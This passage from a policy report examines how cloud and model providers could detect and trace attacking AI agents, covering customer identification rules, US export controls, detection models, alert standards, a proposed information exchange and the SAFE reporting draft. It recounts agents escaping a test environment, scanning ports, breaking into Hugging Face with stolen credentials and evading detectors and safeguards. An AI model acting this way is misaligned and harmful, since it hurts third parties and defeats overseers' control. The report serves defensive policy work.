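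The accuracy figures that Heim and colleagues cite come from 2022 and earlier. One set of tests used the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which has technical records from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. Classifiers trained on these records could tell ten types of model architecture apart with 95% accuracy. Other researchers reached similar accuracy for scientific computing jobs, in some cases from power use alone.

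These figures probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, with more standardised software than real customers use and only a few hardware set-ups. Customers with something to hide would also disguise their work. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

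A more basic problem for detecting agents is that the classifiers identified the type of model, not what somebody had asked it to do. When a customer-service chatbot and a hacking agent run on the same open-weight model, even a perfect classifier of this kind would put them in the same category.

Heim and colleagues suggest that providers combine the classifier with customer checks. The provider would first identify customers whose hardware could train a frontier model, verify who they are and ask what they intend to run. It would then compare each customer's declaration with the technical data and follow up on any mismatch. The declaration would be the most useful part for detecting agent incidents, because even a small job can visibly contradict it.

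### Why a training-run threshold misses agents

By a rough calculation, even a very active agent uses far less compute than the 2023 threshold. A language model does about two operations per parameter for each token it processes, so a hypothetical model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time would do 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent processes five million tokens a day, which would take this model about 10¹⁸ operations.

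The agent would need 100 million days to reach the threshold of 10²⁶. If 1,200 agents, about as many as found each other on the message board at OpenAI, worked at that rate for a year, they would use less than half a percent of the threshold. Agents also reread a lot of text as they work, which could multiply the figure many times, but even a hundredfold increase would leave the group below the threshold.

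Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because the threshold would cover every university laboratory and company chatbot long before it was low enough to cover one agent.

The defences against evasion also depend on the size of the workload. Heim and colleagues consider a developer who splits a training run among several providers so that none of them sees a reportable amount. A new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much computing as the last, so with a threshold just above today's models, the developer would need more than ten providers with enough chips, and finding them unnoticed would be very hard. An attacker running an agent, however, can put its model on one rented machine and its tools on another in an afternoon. Disguising the agent also costs less. Running a training job inefficiently to confuse a classifier could waste millions of dollars, while doubling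 the cost of an agent that runs for $75 a day wastes another $75 a day.

Heim and colleagues mention that rules for deployed systems could consider whether a system has internet access and can act with little supervision. These traits would describe an agent much better than its use of chips does. A provider can see that a machine is online, but it would mostly have to rely on what the customer says about how closely the system is supervised.

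### A phone line, a trace and a shut-off power

An earlier proposal suits agent incidents better because it starts from an incident that has already happened. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is mainly about how AI developers can restrict a model that turns out to be dangerous after release. A developer can't do that with a model that has been stolen or that anyone can download, so an appendix, which draws heavily on Heim's then unpublished work, discusses the role of the companies whose machines run the model.

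One proposal is a "phone line" between compute providers and governments or law enforcement. The authorities could alert a provider to misuse and would have the power to have it stopped. After an incident, the provider would help establish who had rented the machines and whose model was running on them. Watermarks or signatures in the model's output might help with this. Developers, providers and regulators would agree beforehand on a playbook covering who has which information, who decides and when they must inform one another.

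O'Brien and colleagues compare this with websites that sell illegal drugs. The people behind such a site often stay anonymous, but the authorities can still have its servers shut down. The comparison is fair because the host acts on a report of harm, so nobody has to recognise an AI agent from its power use.

The weak point is finding the right host, which the paper acknowledges needs more work. In the Hugging Face case, a trace from the victim would have led to the sandbox that a Modal customer had left open, and investigators would have learned nothing about OpenAI from that customer's name and payment details. Modal would have had to find out who was connecting to the sandbox, and the address it found might have belonged to another relay. Each step could require contacting a different company, possibly in a different country.

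Shutting a machine down quickly can also destroy evidence. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from that sandbox during the attack, and those logs might have been lost if Modal had deleted the container. The playbook would need to have hosts save a copy of the machine before shutting it down, or cut its network connection and leave it running.

O'Brien and colleagues also suggest identity checks or reports for customers who rent large amounts of computing, such as a new customer who rents more than 1,000 chips for three months. A customer running an agent's model on eight to 16 chips would be far below that. A phone line could reach that customer after an incident, but the proposed check would not cover them beforehand.

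### The US proposal of January 2024

The US government came closest to a general identity check with a rule proposed on 29 January 2024 by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) says that foreign hackers rent American servers, carry out an attack and quickly move to new ones. Some rent through foreign resellers who may not know who they are, which makes it harder to trace the attackers and to find and warn their victims.

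*Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists the main duties. American companies that rent out computing infrastructure would have had to set up a Customer Identification Program, verify their foreign customers' identities and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to report certain transactions in which a foreign customer could train a large AI model that might be used in cyberattacks. Each report would have had to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run.

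The proposal also included two "special measures". The commerce secretary could have restricted accounts from a country where many people used American infrastructure for attacks, or the accounts of a foreign person with a record of such attacks. Either would have required an investigation first.

BIS had already asked for comments in 2021 and received 21. Companies said they did not collect a uniform set of data from new customers, although they normally asked for an email address and a means of payment. Most commenters worried about the cost. Some doubted that the checks would work, because capable attackers know how to get around them, and others expected foreign customers to switch to foreign providers.

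BIS responded partly by offering to exempt providers from the identity checks if they showed that they followed good security practices to deter abuse of their services. This exemption might have been the most useful part of the proposal for detecting agents, since it would have given providers a commercial reason to improve their monitoring. Its usefulness would have depended largely on whether BIS asked for evidence that the monitoring worked.

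The rule covered only foreign customers because the two executive orders behind it, issued in January 2021 and October 2023, relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That act lets the president control transactions with foreign persons during a declared national emergency. A provider would presumably have had to ask all its customers for some information to learn which were foreign, but it would not have had to verify the identity of an American attacker.

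The proposal seems to have stalled, and no final version appears to have followed. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy collected in March 2025. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training-run reports. The 2021 order, which he signed on the last full day of his first term, still provides a basis for the identity checks.

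Even if the rule had taken effect, it would have done little to detect the incidents of 2026. OpenAI is an American company and had no reason to hide its identity from its hosts. If the Russian-speaking attacker in the FortiGate campaign had rented from an American company, he might have had to show a real or well-forged identity document. This could have helped investigators link an internet address to a name, but it wouldn't have made anyone notice his scans sooner.

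### Export controls reach rented chips

In 2026 US lawmakers returned to the question of cloud customers, mainly out of concern about Chinese companies. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that members of Congress Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act on 26 June. The bill would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department. Gottheimer said it would give companies the legal clarity to do so. That clarity might help a provider that had spotted a foreign group's hacking agent, but the bill wouldn't require providers to look for one.

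A binding export control took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says it is meant to prevent companies from getting around restrictions on American chips by using them remotely in other countries. Until then, the bureau had held since 2009 that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

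Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre provides large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The same applies if only the parent company is based there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", added up across linked data centres. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s.

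The rule doesn't require a customer identification programme like the one proposed in 2024, but suppliers will have to ask many of the same questions. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if a data centre refuses to give information about its customers, the supplier is legally presumed to know of a forbidden use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that suppliers and operators may need to find out who their customers' customers are, who owns them and how they use the computing. Data centres that already serve such companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

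Some of these records could help after an agent incident, because a data centre that has traced a reseller's customers can name them as well as the reseller. But a small hacking operation would be well below the rule's limit, since 16 H100s are about 2% of it and 72 are less than a tenth. The rule also isn't aimed at American laboratories whose agents have acted outside their instructions.

### Objections

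The most obvious objection is privacy. Heim and colleagues reply that providers would use technical and billing data, not customers' files, and would check only a small number of large companies. Data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR mainly protect individuals, so company records would raise fewer legal difficulties. This reply is reasonable for training runs but not for agents, whose operators include students and small businesses. Heim and colleagues also note that the 2024 proposal, which covered all foreign customers, drew criticism over privacy and its likely effectiveness.

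Foreign customers may also fear that the US government will misuse its access. In 2022 it used intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts, according to Heim and colleagues. They suggest that providers could report on customers in allied countries to those customers' own governments. For agents, it would probably be better for providers to keep the records themselves and release only those that concern a specific incident. That would still allow a trace if they kept the records long enough.

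Customers might also respond by moving to a country with weaker rules. Heim and colleagues propose an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering. They also consider a "club" of countries that would get advanced chips only if they supervised their compute providers. The November rule already uses American chips as leverage over data centres abroad, though for a different purpose. Chips give less leverage over agents, because the server that runs an agent's tools needs no AI chips and an attacker could rent one almost anywhere.

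Small providers would find the costs hardest to bear and might lose business to the large clouds. BIS wanted to adjust its requirements to a provider's size and risk, and Heim and colleagues suggest that standards agencies could help by supplying free, open-source tools. Exempting small firms entirely would be risky, because an attacker could choose an exempt provider. Requiring providers to keep basic customer records and answer emergency calls at any hour would cost much less than continuous monitoring and be more useful for tracing an agent.

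Several large cloud providers build or finance the models they would be monitoring. Google trains its own models, and Microsoft has close financial ties with OpenAI, as Amazon does with Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider and a developer with a shared interest in rapid progress have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They suggest spot checks, whistleblower protection, operating licences and possibly limits on such partnerships. When the developer owns the data centre, they think regulators may need to inspect it directly.

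In an agent incident, a company that is both host and developer would more likely be tempted to keep quiet than to file a false report. In the ROME case, common ownership helped the developers trace the firewall alert to their agent, but nobody outside heard about it until they mentioned it in a technical report. Breaking up such partnerships could make detection worse by separating the host's logs from the developer's. Requiring the company to pass serious alerts to an outside body would keep the logs together and make it harder for the company to keep an incident quiet.

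A cloud company that sells its own models may also be too eager to report, because some of its customers are rivals. Its monitoring data could show how much computing those rivals use and when they have had a security problem. Heim and colleagues point out that other industries restrict how the owner of a platform can compete on it. A similar rule could separate the staff who handle security alerts from those who develop and sell the company's models.

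## The proposed agent security alert standard and Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange

Investigators can use customer records to find out who rented a machine only after somebody has noticed the attack and traced it to that machine. In May 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and two partner organisations published a plan for detecting and tracing these attacks. In it, Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a common format for public alerts about attacking agents, called the agent security alert standard. They also propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange (ACE), where model and cloud providers would pool their evidence.

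### Discovery, analysis and coordination

The plan divides detection into three functions. Discovery produces signals that an agent is active and may be outside its authorised limits. Analysis determines whether the agent is malicious and which methods and models it uses. Coordination combines evidence from several organisations to establish whether an incident belongs to a larger campaign and who is responsible. In the ROME case, the firewall alarm was the discovery and the comparison with the training logs was the analysis. Coordination was the slow part at Hugging Face, which took a week after cutting off the agents to learn whose they were.

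Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments to prioritize detection, partly because other defensive work depends on it. Nobody can shut down an attacker's machines without finding them first. Policymakers also have almost no data on how often agents carry out attacks, so they can't tell how much to spend on the problem.

Most detection now happens at the victim's end. One reason to move some of it to the origin is that a single detection there could protect many targets. GTG-1002 attacked about 30 organisations through one company's service, so one detection at the source could replace 30 at the targets. It could also come before the damage. Mittelsteadt and colleagues conclude that model and cloud providers have a responsibility to the public, beyond protecting themselves and their customers. But an attack can have several origins. The FortiGate attacker relied on at least two model providers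 and the host of the scanning server, and each would have had to recognise its own part of the attack.

### How much better detection helps

Mittelsteadt and colleagues also claim that modest improvements in detection can sharply reduce attackers' chances of success. They base this on a mathematical model in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026), by Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In the model, a target has several layers of defence, such as passwords, firewalls and restricted permissions. An attacker keeps trying to break a layer until it succeeds, and from then on knows how to get past that layer. Each failed attempt risks detection. When the defenders detect an attacker, they remove it and repair every layer it had broken.

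In his worked example there are 15 layers, each of which fails on 5% of attempts. Such a layer holds 19 times on average before it fails, so an attacker needs 15 × 19 = 285 failed attempts to get through them all. If each of those has a 5% chance of detection, the chance of never being noticed is 0.95²⁸⁵, or about one in 2.2 million. With 100,000 separate attackers, the chance that at least one gets through is

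1 − (1 − 0.95²⁸⁵)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4.4%

The table shows what happens when only the detection rate changes. Lohn gives the results for 5% and 10%, and the other rows use the same formula.

| Chance of detecting each attempt | Chance that one attacker gets through | Chance that at least one of 100,000 does |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 in 5,900 | Almost 100% |
| 4% | 1 in 113,000 | 59% |
| 5% | 1 in 2.2 million | 4.4% |
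| 6% | 1 in 46 million | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1 in 11 trillion | About 1 in 100 million |

Doubling the number of layers, or the number of attempts needed to break each layer, has roughly the same effect as doubling the detection rate, but doubling the number of attackers only doubles the risk. This is why Lohn thinks small improvements in defence can compensate for enormous increases in the number of attacks.

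The claim about modest improvements therefore follows from the model, but the model also implies that a small drop in detection can greatly increase risk. Few defenders know their detection rate to within one percentage point, yet if it falls from 5% to 4%, perhaps because agents have learned to look more like ordinary software, the modeled risk of a breach rises from 4.4% to 59%.

The very small numbers also depend on treating every attempt as a new chance of detection, but real detectors can miss the same attack every time. AgentSpy missed four runs of a backdoor because none of its rules covered the change, and repeating the attack 285 times wouldn't have made detection more likely. Lohn's assumption of full repair is also optimistic, since OpenAI's agents were back on the internet within days of its repairs in early July.

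Lohn also assumes that attackers don't share what they have learned, because defenders might be listening. This is plausible for rival criminals but not for agents that work together. On the message board that OpenAI's agents used, one agent's discovery could help all the others. But some of Lohn's assumptions favour the attackers. He makes all the layers equally strong, which is the easiest arrangement to break for a given average, and he ignores that a repair after one attack might also stop other attackers.

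CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises an opinion piece in which Lohn is more pessimistic, warning that layered defence may break down against adaptive attackers working at large scale. This warning is compatible with his model, because the model's layers hold only as long as the defenders keep detecting attackers and repairing the damage.

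His model describes one target's defences and doesn't include cloud providers or an exchange. It is a good argument for better detection in general, but shared information would improve the numbers in the table only if it reached the target while the attacker was still making attempts.

### A common standard for alerts

When one company publishes an alert, it can help others recognise the same attacker. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, today's alerts about agents do this badly. Some list the attackers' methods systematically, while others mention them in passing throughout a narrative, and few include specific indicators. Companies name a product, such as Gemini or Claude Code, without the model version, and say little about how the attackers coordinated their agents or got around safeguards. They also make claims about attribution and automation without enough evidence or clear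 definitions. OpenAI publishes its reports only every few months, and companies choose which "partners" to warn before publication.

Small organisations have the most to gain from better public alerts, because many lack the staff to join an information-sharing body or make sense of the raw data it sends out. The proposed standard would require alerts in two forms, one for people to read and one for software to process automatically. A company's security system could then search its logs for a new indicator within minutes, without waiting for an analyst to copy it out of a report.

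The standard would also define terms such as "AI agent" and "degree of attack automation". The second definition matters because the agents' share of an attack depends on how it is measured. In a hypothetical attack, a person spends 80 hours writing the software. Agents then work for nine hours and issue 990 of the 1,000 commands, while the person spends one hour approving steps and issues the other ten. The agents' share is 99% by commands and 90% by working time during the attack, or 10% by working time if preparation is included. Anthropic's estimate for GTG-1002 has the same ambiguity.

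A new model version may behave differently and leave different traces. An alert that names the version lets other companies study those traces, and lets the model provider check whether its current safeguards would stop the same attack. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also propose that alerts describe the software that coordinated the agents and the methods used to bypass the model's safeguards. Publishing a working bypass would help other attackers, so some of these details would probably have to go only to companies that can fix the weakness.

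Timing involves a similar trade-off. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest starting from the customs for disclosing software flaws, in which researchers usually give the maker time to prepare a fix before they publish. With agents, a delay lets an attacker banned by one model provider switch to another that hasn't yet been warned. But attackers, and perhaps their agents, can read a public alert and change their methods. The proposal sets no deadline. One solution would be to warn other providers within hours and publish the full alert once they have had time to act.

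### Which indicators to share

Security specialists use a ranking called the Pyramid of Pain, which orders indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to change. The proposed standard would give the most weight to those near the top, which are the hardest to change. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Indicator | Example | What the attacker must do to change it | Priority in the proposal |
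|---|---|---|---|
| Internet addresses, domain names, file fingerprints | The two addresses Amazon published in the FortiGate case | Rent another server or alter a file | Low |
| Patterns of behaviour | Scanning firewalls, logging in to one, then copying its settings | Redesign part of the attack | Included, though methods for describing these patterns are still immature |
| Use of tools | An unusual sequence of tools, or the traffic a tool produces | Find other tools that can do the job | High |
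| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Breaking in through weak passwords on exposed devices | Plan a different kind of attack | Highest |

File fingerprints are already losing value. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a figure from the security company CrowdStrike that 79% of the attacks it detected in 2025 involved no malware, so there was no malicious file to recognise. Agents can also rewrite their code as they go. Some steps are harder to avoid because the attack can't succeed without them, such as getting the data out in a data theft.

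However, innocent users do many of the same things. Backing up a database also sends out a lot of data, and professional security testers try weak passwords. An indicator near the top of the pyramid may stay valid for years but still produce far more false alarms than an internet address that only one attacker has used.

The Hugging Face case is a good argument for giving more weight to the indicators at the bottom of the pyramid. Both companies found the same credentials, storage account and hostname. An attacker could easily have changed these, but they were specific enough to connect the two investigations. A list of techniques would have matched hundreds of other break-ins. Mittelsteadt and colleagues keep these low-level indicators in the standard, mainly because they add context and speed up repairs. They should be near the top of the list for linking two halves of one incident, and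 they should reach other companies quickly.

An industry group could draft the standard quickly and revise it often. The first candidate is the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A more widely trusted body such as NIST could formalise the alert standard later. Mittelsteadt and colleagues admit that companies may ignore the standard or adopt it unevenly, and that some basic concepts are still too unclear to support a lasting standard.

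### What providers could learn by pooling weak evidence

An alert is useful once somebody has recognised an attack. If an attacker spreads the work over several companies, each may have only a suspicion too weak to publish. Pooling these suspicions can make the attack much easier to detect.

In a made-up example, one workload in 100,000 is malicious. A model provider, a sandbox host and a cloud provider each see part of the same workload, and each notices something that is ten times as likely in an attack as in innocent work. The odds of an attack start at 1 to 99,999, and each of these observations multiplies them by ten.

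| Evidence considered | Odds of an attack | Approximate chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99,999 | 1 in 100,000 |
| One provider's | 10 to 99,999 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two providers' | 100 to 99,999 | 1 in 1,000 |
| All three providers' | 1,000 to 99,999 | 1 in 100 |

No provider would investigate a workload with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being malicious. At 1 in 100, it might be worth checking the logs or calling the customer. Those odds would still be a poor reason to suspend the account, since 99 out of 100 such customers would be innocent.

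A provider also has to consider how many alerts it would get. Suppose each sign appears in half of all attacks and 5% of innocent workloads, and that all three providers can see a million workloads, ten of them malicious. Each provider alone would flag about 50,000 innocent workloads. Requiring all three signs would reduce that to about 125, but would catch only one or two of the ten attacks on average. Requiring at least two signs would catch about five attacks and flag about 7,250 innocent workloads. Security teams can't easily review that many alerts. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which security centres received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and left 67% of them unreviewed.

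The calculation assumes the signs are independent, as it does when combining signs from a single detector, but an authorised security test could easily produce all three. If the first sign is ten times as likely in an attack as otherwise, but each later sign is only twice as likely in an attack once the first has appeared, the odds rise by a factor of 10 × 2 × 2 = 40. The chance of an attack is then only about 1 in 2,500.

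The providers must also know that they are looking at the same workload. If three providers each have a list of 50,000 suspicious workloads and no way to match them, there are 125 trillion possible combinations. Comparing times and customer names would rule out most of these, but an attacker can use a different name with each provider.

### Agent identifiers

Agent identifiers could fill this gap. An agent identifier is a lasting credential that an agent presents to each service it uses. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend that it include a unique number, ideally one that the service can verify cryptographically, and a description of the agent, such as who operates it, which model it uses and what it may do. The service can check a registry to see whether the credential is genuine and still valid.

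In a hypothetical example, a hospital's agent submits claims to an insurer using a credential that covers only this task. When the agent asks for a patient's old insurance records, the insurer blocks it and uses the credential to find and contact the hospital. The hospital discovers that a malicious prompt has hijacked its agent. The insurer also sends the agent's identifier to the health sector's information-sharing body so that other companies can search their logs for it.

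Without an identifier, the insurer might see only an unusual request from a cloud provider's address. The identifier would narrow what Chocron and colleagues call the observability gap, because the service that sees the agent's actions could find out who runs it. If three companies' reports included the same identifier, an exchange could link their evidence. The companies could use a pseudonym for the agent, so the exchange could match the reports without learning which customer they concern.

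Identifiers would work best for hijacked agents. An attacker who runs an open-weight model can leave the identifier out, and one who has identifiers can keep replacing them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge these limits but point out that a missing or invalid identifier is still useful information, since a service can apply stricter checks to unidentified agents. However, a service can infer almost nothing from a missing identifier until enough legitimate agents carry one.

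OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face break-in would probably not have carried valid identifiers. They had left the environment where OpenAI could have attached a credential to their requests, and they were using stolen credentials. Agents that use websites through an ordinary browser are also hard to identify, because they look like human users and have no standard place to present a credential.

Companies are already developing several incompatible systems for identifying agents. Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth, for example, lets a website verify which organisation sent an agent but doesn't distinguish between that organisation's agents. Two reports about the same large company could therefore each concern any one of thousands of agents. The Frontier Model Forum treats agent identity as an open problem because the usual login systems are designed for predictable software acting for a single person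 or machine. An agent may start other agents and pass on some of its permissions, so an identifier may need to record a chain of responsibility.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that governments begin with critical infrastructure, especially healthcare and finance, where regulators already set security rules. Hospitals and banks could refuse agents without identifiers, which would give model providers a commercial reason to issue them. Compute providers would benefit even if they didn't check the identifiers themselves, because if a bank reported a suspicious one, the exchange could look for it in reports from clouds and sandbox hosts.

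### How the exchange would work

The proposed exchange would collect signals from its members, analyse them together and send warnings to the companies and public bodies concerned. It might later coordinate the shutdown of attacking agents. Existing information-sharing bodies usually serve one industry or country, whereas the exchange would bring together the companies whose systems agents pass through, wherever the agents' victims are.

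Mittelsteadt and colleagues want model providers of all sizes to join, because attackers can use a small provider's model for one step of an attack. Cloud providers would add information about open-weight models running on rented machines. They could also spot large groups of agents and unusual use of chips, although a single agent uses so little computing that it may not stand out. Members should come from many countries, but companies share more freely within a small group they trust. A possible compromise is an inner group for the most important members. The financial industry has used such a group, made up of large companies, within an information-sharing body that has members in more than 70 countries.

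The plan leaves the choice of funding and structure open.

| Option | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Industry runs the exchange with government sponsorship | A contract can require it to serve the public | Government funding may stop |
| Members pay fees | More stable funding | Organisations that can't pay may miss warnings |
| One central body | It can compare all the evidence | Legal and political obstacles, and a single point of failure |
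| A central body with regional or sectoral branches | Branches keep some control while sharing analysis | Data quality may vary |
| Separate national or regional bodies | Easier for governments to accept | Slower decisions and inconsistent analysis |

The United States is the most obvious sponsor because so many of the largest cloud and AI companies are based there. But Mittelsteadt and colleagues worry about cuts to US cybersecurity funding, and suggest a trusted middle power or a group of governments as alternatives. A central body with branches seems best suited to the pooling example, since somebody has to compare evidence from all three providers. Separate national bodies could do this only if they exchanged signals almost as quickly as a single body would.

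### Sensors like those of US electric utilities

In the pooling example, no single provider has enough evidence to file a report. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore consider having members send data automatically instead of waiting until they suspect something. They base this on the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP), in which US electric utilities install a device that passively records network activity and sends it to a central team in near-real time. The team can spot an attack on several utilities before any of them recognises it.

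The exchange could place similar sensors at the gateways where customers' software calls a member's services, to detect signs such as an unusual chain of tools or one agent directing many others. Alternatively, members could run a network of decoys and share the records. This would reveal much less about real customers, but it would miss any agent that didn't touch a decoy.

CRISP covers about 70% of the North American electricity market, which is good evidence that companies will accept automatic sharing. It is weaker evidence that the arrangement would work for cloud providers, because they would be sharing records of their customers' activity to protect strangers, while utilities share records of their own networks to protect themselves. Some customers rent from a cloud provider because it promises to leave their data alone. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also cite CRISP's "global membership"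 as grounds for optimism, but the coverage figure they give is only for North America.

The sensors would also miss an agent that runs on the same rented machine as its open-weight model, because its calls to the model never pass through a provider's gateway. Detecting such agents would have to rely on decoys, network records and reports from victims.

Technical methods could reduce the privacy risk. For example, secure multi-party computation lets several companies check whether the same suspicious account appears on all their lists without sharing the lists. Such methods add cost and may be slow. A breach of the exchange could also expose customer data, and it could help attackers avoid detection by revealing the signs that members look for.

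### The Global Signal Exchange as a precedent

The closest model for the exchange is the Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024 to combat fraud and scams. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, it has grown from 40 million signals to more than 700 million, and about 60% of the signals it shares are new to the organisations that receive them. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have all supported it, which suggests that competitors can work together on a common threat. Most members pay, but some, such as national police forces, can use it for free.

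The 60% figure supports the main argument for pooling, which is that companies often lack information that others already have. It doesn't show how many scams the exchange has stopped or how many of its signals were false. Pooling is also harder for agent incidents than for scams. A company can check a fraudulent web address by visiting it, and the address is rarely confidential. Evidence about an agent may include confidential prompts and business records, and two companies may have to combine their evidence before either can tell that anything is wrong.

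The fraud exchange is therefore a better precedent for sharing confirmed indicators than for continuous monitoring. An agent exchange could start the same way, by sharing attackers' addresses, stolen credentials and account details. This would not help the three providers in the pooling example, who have only weak suspicions. But it would have suited Hugging Face in July, when it knew it was under attack and needed to find out whose agents were responsible.

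### Does the Frontier Model Forum leave out cloud platforms?

Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that the Frontier Model Forum can't do the job of the proposed Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange because its membership definition "structurally excludes cloud platforms and other infrastructure providers". Members must have the expertise and resources to develop frontier AI models or deploy them at scale.

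The companies behind the largest clouds, AWS, Google Cloud and Azure, all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so the claim is wrong about them. Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) names a director at Amazon Web Services among the members' representatives. Amazon joined in May 2024, two years before the exchange was proposed.

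The claim is more accurate for companies that only rent out machines. A chip rental firm or a sandbox host such as Modal probably wouldn't meet the definition, though Modal's records could have helped explain the Hugging Face break-in. All six members are American. Alibaba trains its own models and runs a large cloud, so it might qualify on technical ability, but it isn't a member.

A company can also be a member and send a policy director to meetings without sharing its cloud records or any of its security team's data with the other members. The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 and published an update in February 2026 on sharing information about AI threats and vulnerabilities, but the titles of the announcement and the update don't mention cloud telemetry.

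A better objection from Mittelsteadt and colleagues is that the Forum also works on biosecurity and AI policy, and may not give enough attention to agents that carry out attacks. But it already connects three major clouds with three other leading AI developers. Adding a separate membership category for hosts and foreign providers might be quicker than building a new organisation, if the present members agreed to share operational data. The Forum could at least test the idea with its current cloud members.

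### Doubts and responses since May 2026

Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that much remains uncertain. Companies may fear legal trouble, leaks and the loss of trade secrets, and sharing takes staff time that mainly benefits others. Nobody yet knows the smallest set of data that would reliably reveal an attacking agent. This is a serious problem for the sensors, because members can't yet limit what they share to the necessary minimum. The proposal therefore recommends a pilot with a few companies from different sectors. It also asks the US Congress to commission a detailed plan for the exchange.

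No government or major provider appears to have publicly committed to building the exchange, though several related efforts have begun. The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reports that the US government is bringing AI developers together with essential services such as banks, hospitals and energy networks. Participants will share software flaws found by advanced AI and coordinate their responses. This could eliminate some of the flaws that agents exploit, but it wouldn't help a cloud provider identify which of its customers are running agents.

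In late August, more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter on AI-powered attacks. The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that the signatories called on governments to share intelligence, coordinate cyber defence and provide funding. They also wanted technology providers to help lead the response. The letter did not commit anyone to a specific amount of money.

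The closest industry response is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reports that an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations published the plan on 4 August. Like the alert standard, SAFE could produce machine-readable detection rules. Its draft also calls for confidential reports of incidents and near misses, which suits the Hugging Face case better than the proposed exchange does. Mittelsteadt and colleagues designed that exchange to find malicious agents passing through its members' systems, but the agents at Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which would have been a member. OpenAI would have had to report its own agents' port scanning in June, when its staff saw no reason to stop the test.

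## The SAFE draft: shared reporting of agent incidents and common log formats

SAFE would search its members' confidential reports for recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them. Membership would be voluntary. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, published the draft for comment on 4 August. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat led the drafting. They belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which was one week old at the time, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

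### What members would report, and when

According to Axios, members would agree to report cases in which an AI system accesses or exploits another party's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that the probing is unauthorised. They would also report certain near misses.

Reports of near misses may be the most useful. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news, although other companies running similar agents need to know about it. The usual procedure for disclosing software flaws gives each flaw a number and leads to a patch. Krell thinks this doesn't suit agents, because there may be nothing to patch when an agent uses access it shouldn't have had.

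The number of reports a company would have to make depends on which near misses count. Uber monitors more than 200,000 agent sessions a day, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. If one session in a thousand included a refused login at another company, and every refusal counted, Uber would have to report more than 200 near misses a day.

Axios also quotes the draft's rule on motive: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A company would have to report a break-in even if it believed the target was a simulation. The rule covers Anthropic's three break-ins during cybersecurity tests. It would also make reporting easier for hosts, who can see that a customer's machine logged in to someone else's server but can't see why. They would still have to work out whether the server's owner had authorized the login.

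The condition about suspicion is weaker. OpenAI's responders found port scanning in June and thought it was normal, so this condition probably wouldn't have required them to report it. The condition might also discourage staff from putting their suspicions in writing. A warning from a cloud provider would help, because an operator who has received one can't easily claim to have suspected nothing.

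The deadlines below come from Axios and Cybersecurity Dive.

| Deadline | What the member does | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies affected organisations | None given |
| 72 hours | Notifies customers of a data exposure | The exposure must be "credible" |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE an initial confidential report | None given |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report | When appropriate, and subject to security, legal and investigative constraints |
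| 90 days | Gives an update on repairs | None given |

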